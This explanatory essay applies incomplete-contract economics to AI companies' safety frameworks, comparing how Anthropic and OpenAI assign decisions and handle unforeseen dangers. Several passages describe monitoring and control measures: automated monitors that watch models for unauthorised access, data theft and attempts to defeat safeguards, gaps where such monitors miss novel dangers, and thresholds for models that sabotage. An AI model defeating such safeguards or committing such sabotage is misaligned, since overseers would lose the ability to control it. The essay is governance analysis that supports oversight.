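# Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts as a limit on fixed AI safety commitments

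## What incomplete contracts and AI safety frameworks are

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The drafters write it before the models exist, so events can occur that the text does not mention. Contracts have the same problem, and economists have argued since the 1980s about how much it limits what people can bind themselves to.

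The rental of a London flat in 1902 is a simple example of an incomplete contract. On 20 June C. S. Henry agreed to rent Paul Krell's rooms on Pall Mall for the two days on which Edward VII's coronation procession was due to pass. He paid £25 of the £75 at once. Then the king fell ill, the procession was postponed, and Henry refused to pay the rest. The letters that made up the agreement fixed a price and dates but did not mention the procession or its possible postponement. The Court of Appeal excused Henry from the remaining £50 because both sides had understood the procession to be the purpose of the rental. The court did not excuse a Mr Chandler, who had taken a room on the same street for £141 15s, because his payment had fallen due before the postponement.

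Henry's agreement was an incomplete contract. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, the economist Eric Maskin (2002) gives a loose definition that is good enough for most purposes. A contract is incomplete if its terms depend less on the "state of the world", meaning how the future turns out, than the parties would like. Suppose two people agree today to trade a good whose characteristics are not yet settled. If the terms of trade are the same however the good turns out, the contract is incomplete. Because the definition depends on what the parties want, a contract that ignores the weather is complete if neither of them cares about it.

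### Three causes of incompleteness

One cause is unverifiable facts, which the parties know but cannot prove to whoever enforces the agreement. For example, a supplier and a customer may both know what a part cost to make, but a judge may have no way to find out. AI safety frameworks also contain promises that depend on such facts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. During the delay, it must build a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic believes about its lead, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies.

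Maskin's next cause covers events that the parties cannot foresee or cannot describe, perhaps because the range of possibilities is too vast to think through. The two are worth keeping apart. An unforeseen contingency is one the drafters did not have in mind at all; an indescribable contingency is one they may well expect but cannot specify. Anthropic's policy has a plain instance of the latter, where the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or on what measures will then make it safe. For an unforeseen event there can be no such clause, since writing the clause would mean foreseeing the event. What drafters can supply is a procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "fast-track" for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because the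 company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. It provides for an urgent meeting of minds without any indication of what the meeting will be about. (Maskin himself doubts that indescribable events do much harm to a contract, so long as the parties can put odds on their gains and losses.)

The last cause is cost. The parties may foresee an event and still find it too expensive to write down. Maskin sets this cause aside because economists have no accepted way of measuring what a clause costs, but examples are easy to find in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed so often that asking the board to approve each of them was impractical. Five months later it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards before reaching that level, because it said doing so would add "unnecessary complexity".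 But the 2024 entry in the policy's changelog also gives a reason related to foresight, which is that tests fixed in advance may miss emerging risks. Real clauses are often incomplete for more than one reason. The cause is also unclear in Henry's letters. Anyone could have described a postponed procession in one line, and he and Krell either did not think of it or did not think it worth writing down.

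The remedy depends on the cause. An auditor with good access can make an unverifiable fact verifiable, and more drafting time allows for more clauses, but neither helps with an event that nobody can describe.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and all twelve include some provision for updating the text.

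OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows how the parts fit together. It begins with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. In this one, a single malicious user with a model that can break into well-defended software might attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI gives a danger this full treatment only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody has yet worked out cannot meet the first two criteria. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories"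 for dangers that are only partly worked out, but someone must have thought of those too.

OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These are the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. At High, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before it releases the model, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development.

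To assess a model, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores, fixed in advance, that suggest it may have crossed a threshold. They send the results to an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper work, such as trials by outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, not just the test scores, and judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can reject the group's advice or act without it. The board can reverse the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time a model had reached the framework's highest level.

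Anthropic's framework used to work in much the same way, with fixed lists of controls for each level. Since February 2026 it has relied more on argument. Every three to six months the company publishes a report on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is adequate. If the case relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) on eight main claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Much of the case depends on this claim, because an assessment organised around known routes to harm can miss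 routes that are not on its list.

### How a framework differs from a contract

All this can read like contract terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current version opens with the words "voluntary framework", which is closer to the legal position.

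A party to a contract cannot change it without the other parties' agreement, but an AI company can change its safety framework without the agreement of anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, that the company had always been able to revise its policy, though readers easily got the impression that it had committed not to.

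Anthropic is the sole author of its safety policy and can change it without anyone else's consent, which a party to a contract cannot do. The first version of the policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late and that the next version extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse itself and had a decent reason for the change, because the short interval had produced rushed tests.

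The people a framework is meant to protect have not signed it either. These are the people who would die in an engineered epidemic or lose their savings in a cyberattack, and most have never heard of the document. They cannot bargain over its terms or demand something in return when the developer relaxes them.

Enforcement is correspondingly weak. Courts play little part in it, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. Otherwise the main sanction is public criticism, which can hurt a company's reputation but cannot force it to act. For example, after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when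 required* went through the timing rules in the company's policy almost as a legal brief would.

These differences affect how much of contract theory carries over. In Maskin's analysis, either party can veto a change to the contract, and an enforcer can impose fines. A result about what a contract can achieve may not hold for a framework without the veto and the enforcer. The definition of incompleteness also needs adjusting. A contract is incomplete relative to what the parties would like, but a framework's author and the people it protects may want different things. A developer may be content with a vague clause that the public would prefer to see made more specific.

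### Four situations that look alike

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework. A revision is weak evidence that the old text had a gap, meaning a case for which it gave no instruction, because developers change their frameworks for several reasons. Four situations in particular are easy to confuse.

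**A danger nobody imagined** is an unforeseen contingency in the strict sense. It is the hardest kind to establish, because a danger's absence from a text does not prove that the drafters never thought of it. For example, in testing, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners. In a footnote to its account of the model, Anthropic states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Only four months earlier, METR had listed cyber operations among the threat models in the policy's previous version, so Anthropic had already thought of the danger.

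**A danger imagined but misdescribed.** Drafters may foresee a danger but word the commitment so narrowly that it misses that danger, or so broadly that it covers things they never meant. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was too broad. A model would cross it if it could "significantly help" certain well-supported teams make such weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed the threshold simply by making those teams more productive in general. The company applied the threshold as it had intended and rewrote it in May, so that a model now crosses it only if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons.

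In April 2025, OpenAI knew that a model might one day reach the Critical level but did not know which safeguards would then be enough. It deliberately left that entry in its framework open and set a default, under which it halts further development until it has specified the safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* was citing early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had foreseen this contingency, since the framework already had an entry for it. A blank with a default is much less dangerous than a blank without one, because the developer has an instruction to follow while it works out the rest.

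**A commitment has no gap if its author foresaw the event and provided for it, even if the author later dislikes the result.** GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew this unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. By Karnofsky's account, the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. Anthropic's reasoning may be right, but it is an argument for changing a rule that covered the event. Similarly, English courts may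 release a party from a contract when an event has destroyed the contract's purpose, but not merely because the bargain has turned out badly.

### Four views on what to do about it

People who accept that no text can list every event still disagree about what its drafters should do.

- On one view, the text should settle who decides when its instructions run out, and leave the decision itself until then.
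- On another, the drafters can promise outcomes, stated as gains and losses, and fill in the physical details once they know them.
- A view with much support among developers is that safety commitments should stay easy to revise, because early drafts will contain mistakes that only experience can expose.
- Its opponents want commitments to stay firm in spite of their gaps, because an author who can rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes costly has not bound itself to anything.

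## The view that a contract should settle who decides

The drafters of a contract can specify who will decide what to do in an event they have not imagined, even though they cannot specify what the decision should be. Economists use the term "residual control right" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The idea comes from Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), who asked in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* what a company gains by buying a supplier instead of signing a contract with one. They answered that owning a machine or a building means having the right to control its use in every way that no contract has already settled. This right applies to unforeseen events without anyone having to list them.

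One of Grossman and Hart's examples is an insurance agent's list of clients. The agent and the insurer can agree on a commission, but they cannot write down everything the insurer might do later, such as dropping a type of cover. Only an agent who owns the list can then take the clients to another insurer. Grossman and Hart argued that agents should own the list where renewals depend heavily on their efforts, as in property insurance, and insurers should own it where renewals depend less on those efforts, as in life insurance. They found that the industry roughly followed this pattern.

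### The hold-up problem

Ownership matters because it affects what each side does before the unforeseen event, when it expects to bargain later. Once the event has happened, both sides can see it and can bargain their way to a sensible decision, whoever the owner is.

Suppose a supplier stamps car parts on a press, and the contract does not cover how to use the press for next year's model, which nobody has designed yet. By spending 6 now on learning new ways to work the press, the supplier can add 10 to what it and the carmaker will earn together, a net gain of 4. But if the supplier needs the carmaker's agreement to use the press in the new way, the carmaker can hold out for a share. By then the supplier has already spent the 6 and cannot recover it by walking away, so the two firms bargain over the whole 10. If they split it equally, the supplier receives 5 and is 1 worse off than if it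 had not invested. A supplier that expects this will not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

If the supplier has the right to decide how to use the press, it needs nobody's agreement. It keeps the 10 and makes a profit of 4, so it invests.

Giving the supplier this right weakens the carmaker's incentive to invest. Suppose the carmaker could spend 5 on redesigning its parts to suit the press, which would add 8. If the carmaker controls the press, it keeps the 8 and does the work. If the supplier controls the press, the carmaker has to bargain for its use, expects to keep only 4 of the 8, and leaves the parts as they are. The net gain is therefore 4 if the supplier controls the press and 3 if the carmaker does, compared with 7 if both invested. If each firm needs the other's consent, neither invests and the gain is zero. With these numbers the supplier should control the press,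 and in general control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the argument to many people and many assets in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. They included employees who own nothing, and whose effort depends on who controls the assets they work with. They also found that it is never best to give two people a veto over the same asset, for much the same reason that joint control of the press leads to no investment.

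Fixing prices in advance does not fully avoid the problem. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) studied a buyer and a seller who agree on one price if they trade and another if they do not. A court can see whether they traded, but not which of them refused. Either side can therefore refuse to trade at the agreed price and force a new negotiation whenever the terms turn out badly for it. Both sides expect this and generally invest too little, because the agreed prices only partly protect their investments. Economists long disputed whether a cleverer contract could do better, and Hart and Moore (1999) and Ilya Segal (1999) defended the pessimistic view.

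### Control that changes hands

A contract can pass the right to decide from one party to the other when something observable happens. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1992) showed why this can be better than leaving the right with one party.

A numerical example illustrates their argument. An entrepreneur with no money needs 63 from an investor, who will receive everything the project earns. Running the project gives the entrepreneur satisfaction worth 40 to her, which she cannot transfer. Later, someone will have to decide whether to continue the project or sell it. Selling brings in 70. Continuing brings in 60 if business is good and 20 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Counting her satisfaction, continuing is worth 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, so it is better than selling only when business is good.

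If the investor always decides, he always sells, because he gets 70 from selling and only 60 from carrying on. In good times this destroys 30 of value. The entrepreneur would pay him the 10 he would lose by carrying on, but she has no money.

If the entrepreneur always decides, she carries on unless somebody pays her at least 40 to stop. In bad times the investor gains 50 from a sale, so he might pay her 45 and end up with 25. He gets 60 in good times, so his average return is 42.5, and he will not put in 63.

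But if she decides in good times and he decides in bad times, the investor receives 60 or 70, an average of 65. He puts up the money, and they make the right choice in both cases. They only need a signal that a court can verify and that tends to go with bad times, such as a missed loan payment. Ordinary debt works roughly this way. The borrower runs the business as long as she pays, and creditors gain power over it when she stops, without anyone having to describe in advance what might go wrong.

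This is attractive for safety frameworks, whose drafters expect trouble they cannot describe. But they must choose the signal in advance, and a danger nobody imagined may not set it off.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The residual rights described below are those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
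| Who decides whether a model goes ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who settles unclear wording | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, on whether a model falls under the framework |
| What the board can do | Must approve, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors | May reverse a decision or order a different course |
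| Who changes the text | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's recommendation; the board may reverse |

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company promised to "evolve" it. Six weeks later, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, but OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by early December.

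At Anthropic, the officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which is about as close as a framework gets to a pure residual control right. The officer and the chief executive approve a risk report before promptly sharing it with the board and the Trust, so those two bodies ordinarily learn of the decision after it has been made. Since April 2026, the Trust, which Anthropic set up to elect some of its directors, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers.

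OpenAI is more open about leaving the residual right with its chief executive. It states that the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" a decision. Leadership appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above them and can review decisions and demand reports.

The committee may have gained power since 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, described it as having the final say on new models, including Astra. OpenAI's framework is weaker, since the chief executive's decision stands unless the board acts. This difference matters most for dangers the framework does not mention, because a body that must approve every release has to look at each one, while a body that can only reverse decisions has to notice a problem first.

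If the decisions are what count, a company can change its policy in practice by changing who makes them, without editing the text. The committee that Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 is an example. Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Somebody who believes that will probably fill a gap in the text differently from somebody who does not. But he is only one member of the committee, and he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

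OpenAI has another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Several officials, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel, can propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval. The company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

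### Signals in the frameworks

The closest match to Aghion and Bolton's scheme is Anthropic's rule that the board and the Trust must also approve a risk report if comparison with competitors "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The rule sensibly passes control upwards when the case for safety depends on other companies' carelessness.

The signal is the weak point, because whether an argument played a major role is a matter of opinion, while a court can check whether a borrower missed a loan payment. Anthropic does not name anyone to settle the matter, and questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would lose the power to decide alone. This is like letting a borrower rule on whether she is in default. The officer might rule honestly, and many staff see the reports and could protest otherwise. But the people who write the risk report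 also have some reason to word it so that the comparison seems to have played only a minor role.

Another clause in the same policy handles this better. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make the finding about redactions, so none of them alone can prevent it. The other condition is less secure. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic changed the definition of that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, remarking that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both revisions may have been improvements, but they let the company redefine a condition that binds it, and a lender would hesitate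 to let a borrower redefine default in the same way.

OpenAI limits when it may relax its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, but it does not change who decides. It may relax them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it rigorously confirms this and judges that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's clause, but OpenAI's leadership still judges whether the company has met them.

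OpenAI did adopt a transfer of control in August 2026, outside its framework. According to OpenAI, automated monitors now watch its most capable models during training and testing with tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on call have the power to stop the work during that half hour and afterwards.

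The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These general signs of trouble can appear even if nobody has worked out why a model would behave that way. Monitoring for them partly answers the worry that drafters must foresee their own signals, but only for dangers that show up in a model's actions inside the company. A model that taught a customer something dangerous in a way nobody had thought of would not set off an alarm about a security boundary.

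### Harm to people outside the company

The theory of residual control rights was developed to explain investment. In Grossman and Hart's model, firms aim to maximize their joint earnings, and the wrong owner causes harm by discouraging useful work. A safety framework, by contrast, is meant to prevent harm to people outside the company.

In the example of the press, everyone with a stake in the decision can bargain over it. Suppose instead that releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer and imposes an expected harm of 30 on the public. If the public could bargain, it would pay the developer between 10 and 30 to hold the model back, and both sides would gain. But the people a framework protects cannot bargain, so the developer releases the model, for an expected net loss of 20. Control over the decision therefore determines whether the harm occurs, whereas for the carmaker and the supplier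 it affected only what they invested beforehand.

The view still applies to AI safety commitments, where the question of who decides is more important, but the rule for choosing the decider does not. Giving control to the party whose investment matters most would favour the developer, since its staff and money produce the models. A rule aimed at preventing harm would favour somebody who bears the harm, or who at least gains nothing from the release. Aghion and Bolton's model is a better guide here than the press, because their entrepreneur has no money and bargaining cannot correct a bad decision.

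Hart and Moore's advice against double vetoes also has different implications for safety. When Anthropic's case depends heavily on its competitors, a report needs the consent of the chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust. In the theory, so many vetoes would discourage investment in whatever needed approval. A safety advocate may welcome that effect, since it gives the company a reason to build a case that does not depend on what its competitors do. But four vetoes can also block a release that would have done more good than harm.

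The theory is harder to apply when the company can take back the right it gives away. The supplier's right to the press is worth having because the carmaker cannot take it back. In Anthropic's policy, the Trust is the best candidate for an independent decider, since its members have no financial stake in the company. Yet the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, so it could remove the Trust's veto over risk reports without the Trust's agreement. The Trust would keep its power to elect directors, which is more durable because it does not come from a policy the company can rewrite. A framework that gives the residual right to somebody else must similarly protect that right from being rewritten by the framework's author, or the author still holds it.

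Investment does matter for one task, finding dangers that nobody has listed. The decider cannot respond to a danger that no one has noticed, and the people most likely to notice are employees without any control rights. Hart and Moore's model predicts that such people will put in less effort if those in charge can deny them the benefit of it. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, described something similar in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are parties to the dispute, and their account does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but the incentive they describe would be real whatever the reason was.

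Anthropic and OpenAI both protect employees who report problems, but their rules were written mainly for breaches of their frameworks. Anthropic's staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about violations or about how the company applies its framework. An employee who notices a danger the framework doesn't mention has no violation to cite, and so has a weaker basis for a report than one who finds that a test was skipped.

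## The view that a contract can promise outcomes instead of describing events

Giving somebody the right to decide later makes sense only if the drafters cannot write a better contract now. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that assumption in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that two people who cannot describe a future event may still know how much they could gain or lose from it, and can write the contract in those terms.

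The argument starts from an awkward assumption in the hold-up models, that the parties can predict the payoff from a good they cannot yet describe. In the example of the press, nobody had designed next year's car, yet the supplier knew that its investment would add 10. If the supplier can predict that figure, it can write it into a contract, and its inability to describe the car may not matter.

### Contracts written in gains and losses

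Maskin and Tirole give a simple case. A buyer will need one particular good next year, but neither she nor the seller has any idea what it will be. It will be worth 10 to her, and every other good will be worth nothing. They agree that the seller will describe a good next year, and that she will either accept it and pay 10 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller earns nothing from the wrong good, so he offers the right one. If this leaves the buyer with too little, he can pay her something when they sign.

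Most cases are harder because the parties must choose among several goods that may have some value. Suppose a carmaker and a supplier expect two ways of making next year's door. One will be worth 10 to the carmaker and cost the supplier 3, and the other will be worth 6 and cost 2. They cannot yet describe either door, so they call them number 1 and number 2, and agree on number 1 because its joint gain is 7 instead of 4. A year later the engineers finish their designs, and number 1 turns out to be a one-piece aluminium panel. Maskin and Tirole call the rule that matches numbers to physical actions a "deciphering key". A full payoff-based contract would specify a number and a payment for every pattern of gains and losses the parties thought possible, and the parties would supply the key afterwards.

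Economists call the result the irrelevance theorem. As Maskin loosely states it, parties who can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs lose nothing by being unable to describe physical events in advance. Under certain conditions, they do as well as parties who can describe those events, though facts that no court can verify may still limit both groups.

### Keeping the parties honest

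A court can check what the seller delivered, but not what it was worth to the buyer or what it cost to make, so under a contract of this kind both parties gain by misreporting those figures. Maskin describes a procedure that makes lying unprofitable.

Suppose the good turns out to be worth 10 to the buyer and to cost the seller 3, and both know this. Their contract said that the buyer would announce the value, the seller would announce the cost, and the price would be the sum of the two announcements minus 6. If both are honest, the price is 10 + 3 − 6 = 7. The buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 4, before subtracting anything they invested earlier.

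The formula solves the hold-up problem. In Maskin's model, the seller's research makes the good more valuable, and the buyer's investment in a component makes the good cheaper to produce. If the research adds 1 to the value, the price rises by 1 and the seller keeps the whole gain. If the component saves 1 in costs, the price falls by 1 and the buyer keeps the gain. Each therefore invests as much as is worthwhile. The 6 only affects how they divide the total. With a contract like this, the carmaker and the supplier in the press example would both invest, for a net gain of 7, compared with at most 4 through ownership.

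The buyer could do better by announcing a value of 6, which would cut the price to 3 and raise her gain to 7. The contract guards against this in stages:

1. The buyer announces a value and the seller announces a cost. Here she says 6 and he truthfully says 3.
2. The seller may challenge her announcement. If he does, she pays him a fine of 5, and he offers her a choice between no trade at a price of 0 and trade at a price of 8. The offer has to be one that she would turn down if she had told the truth. A buyer who valued the good at 6 would lose 2 by paying 8 for it, so she would choose not to trade. This buyer values it at 10 and gains 2 by trading, so she trades, which exposes the lie. The trade goes ahead at 8.
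3. If the seller makes no challenge, the buyer may challenge his announced cost in the same way. Had he claimed a cost of 5, she could have offered him no trade or a sale at 4, which only a seller with lower costs would accept.
4. If nobody makes a challenge, they trade at the price given by the formula.

Lying leaves the buyer with 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, instead of the 3 she would have had by telling the truth. Refusing the trade to keep up the lie would be even worse, because she would pay the fine and get nothing.

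The seller also needs a reason not to challenge an honest buyer. If she truthfully announces 10 and he challenges her, he has to offer her a deal that a buyer with a value of 10 would turn down, such as trade at 12. She chooses no trade, so the challenge fails. He keeps the fine of 5 but must pay a penalty of 10 to an outsider. He loses 5 on net, and he also loses his sale.

| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
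|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and nobody makes a challenge | 3 | 4 |
| Buyer announces 6 and the seller lets it pass | 7 | 0 |
| Buyer announces 6 and the seller challenges | −3 | 10 |
| Buyer is honest and the seller challenges anyway | −5 | −5 |

The court does not have to work out what the good is worth, because the buyer's choice is the evidence. If both sides calculate correctly, they tell the truth and nobody pays a fine. But the fines must be credible, and in the last row of the table the buyer loses 5 despite having been honest. The scheme is tolerable only because the seller has no reason to put her in that position.

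In the general version, one party would have to list every action open to them and what each was worth, which could be very difficult. Maskin and Tirole shorten this task by letting that party propose one action. The other party either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure, and that threat is enough to keep the proposal fair.

Maskin and Tirole do not claim that anybody uses such contracts or should. They wanted to find out what rational parties could achieve, and Maskin adds that familiar arrangements such as auctions and options work on much the same logic. Given their theorem, an economist who believes that unforeseen events limit contracts cannot just point to the difficulty of describing those events, and has to explain why people who can forecast their payoffs would fail to use the forecasts. The most likely explanation is that people cannot forecast their payoffs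 that well, and both economists regretted that nobody had a good theory of such limits.

### When the theorem holds

The parties need not know what will happen, but they must be able to forecast their payoffs: how large the gains and losses could be, how likely each is, and how their own investments change the odds. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people, and such forecasts are even harder to make for a danger that nobody has imagined.

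Both parties must also learn the facts afterwards. The seller could challenge the announcement of 6 only because he knew the good was worth 10. Maskin and Tirole suspected that the theorem would still hold if the parties had some private information, but they did not prove it.

A less obvious condition is called welfare neutrality. A contract is welfare-neutral if it treats two outcomes alike whenever they differ only in ways that no longer affect what either party wants. The procedure reveals the truth by offering the parties choices, so it cannot reveal a fact that would not change either party's choice.

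In one example, a worker makes a widget. Hard work makes a good widget more likely but doesn't guarantee one. It also turns the widget blue, while idleness turns it red, and nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. If the drafters know about the colours, they can promise to pay him for a blue widget, so he doesn't lose his wage to bad luck. If they have never thought of the colours, they cannot recover the information later, because the colour doesn't affect what either party would choose. They then have to tie his pay to quality, which leaves a worker who dislikes risk worse off.

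The same difficulty arises in the standard principal-agent problem, in which an owner hires a manager and cannot observe how hard he works. The owner ties the manager's pay to profit, because profit is evidence of effort. But once the profit has come in, its size does not affect what either of them would choose next, provided that being richer does not change the owner's attitude to risk, so no set of offers could make them reveal it. The contract must therefore name profit as the measure from the start, and the parties do worse if they cannot describe it in advance. Maskin and Tirole point out that nearly all the incomplete-contract models they knew of avoid this problem, so the theorem applies to those models.

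The last condition is that the parties either cannot rewrite the contract or dislike risk. The penalty of 10 for a failed challenge goes to an outsider, and the two parties would rather share it. A lying buyer who expected a share might turn down the trade at 8 to make the challenge fail. To prevent this, Maskin replaces the penalty with a coin toss between the two parties for a large sum. The buyer gains nothing from it on average, but a seller who dislikes risk will do a lot to avoid it. Critics of the theorem have focused on this condition and on private information.

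### Anthropic's move from listed controls to required arguments

A safety framework can also promise outcomes. Its drafters would state how much harm they will tolerate and choose safeguards once they know the danger. Anthropic has moved partway towards this approach.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the safeguards it would need at its next safety level. To protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweep its premises for listening devices. Anybody can check whether a company has done these things. But the policy Anthropic adopted the same month replaced specific safeguards with overall standards they had to meet, so that the company could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.

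Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and version 3.4 keeps the change. Anthropic now regards a list of controls for future models as "overly rigid". For each capability threshold, the policy states what a developer should be able to show by a "strong argument", then lists measures that the argument will probably require.

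| Threshold | What the developer should argue | Measures this will probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it | Restrictions that users cannot reliably get around; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse with such weapons | Similar measures, strong enough to stop well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
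| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | The models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models are unable or disinclined to commit sabotage |
| Automated research | Neither users backed by major states nor the company's own staff will get significant help in causing catastrophic harm, and the models are unlikely to cause it by themselves | All of the above to a higher standard, with controls that even the chief executive could not easily evade |

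The middle column resembles a payoff-based contract because most of it concerns harm and its likelihood. The last column is like a first guess at the deciphering key, and developers can revise that guess as they learn what works.

Promising an outcome has a clear advantage when the danger is new. Suppose somebody gets weapons advice out of a model by a method that none of the filters on a company's list was built to catch. A company that promised only to install those filters has still kept its promise, but one that promised to argue that users are no more likely to cause a catastrophe has to deal with the discovery. A company that promised an outcome can also start using a better safeguard without first amending the text.

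The wording for known weapons covers more than its heading suggests. A model crosses that threshold because of what it can do with chemical or biological weapons, but crossing it requires an argument about catastrophic harm in general. Read literally, the wording would cover a cyberattack that destabilised the world, even though the table has no threshold for cyberattacks.

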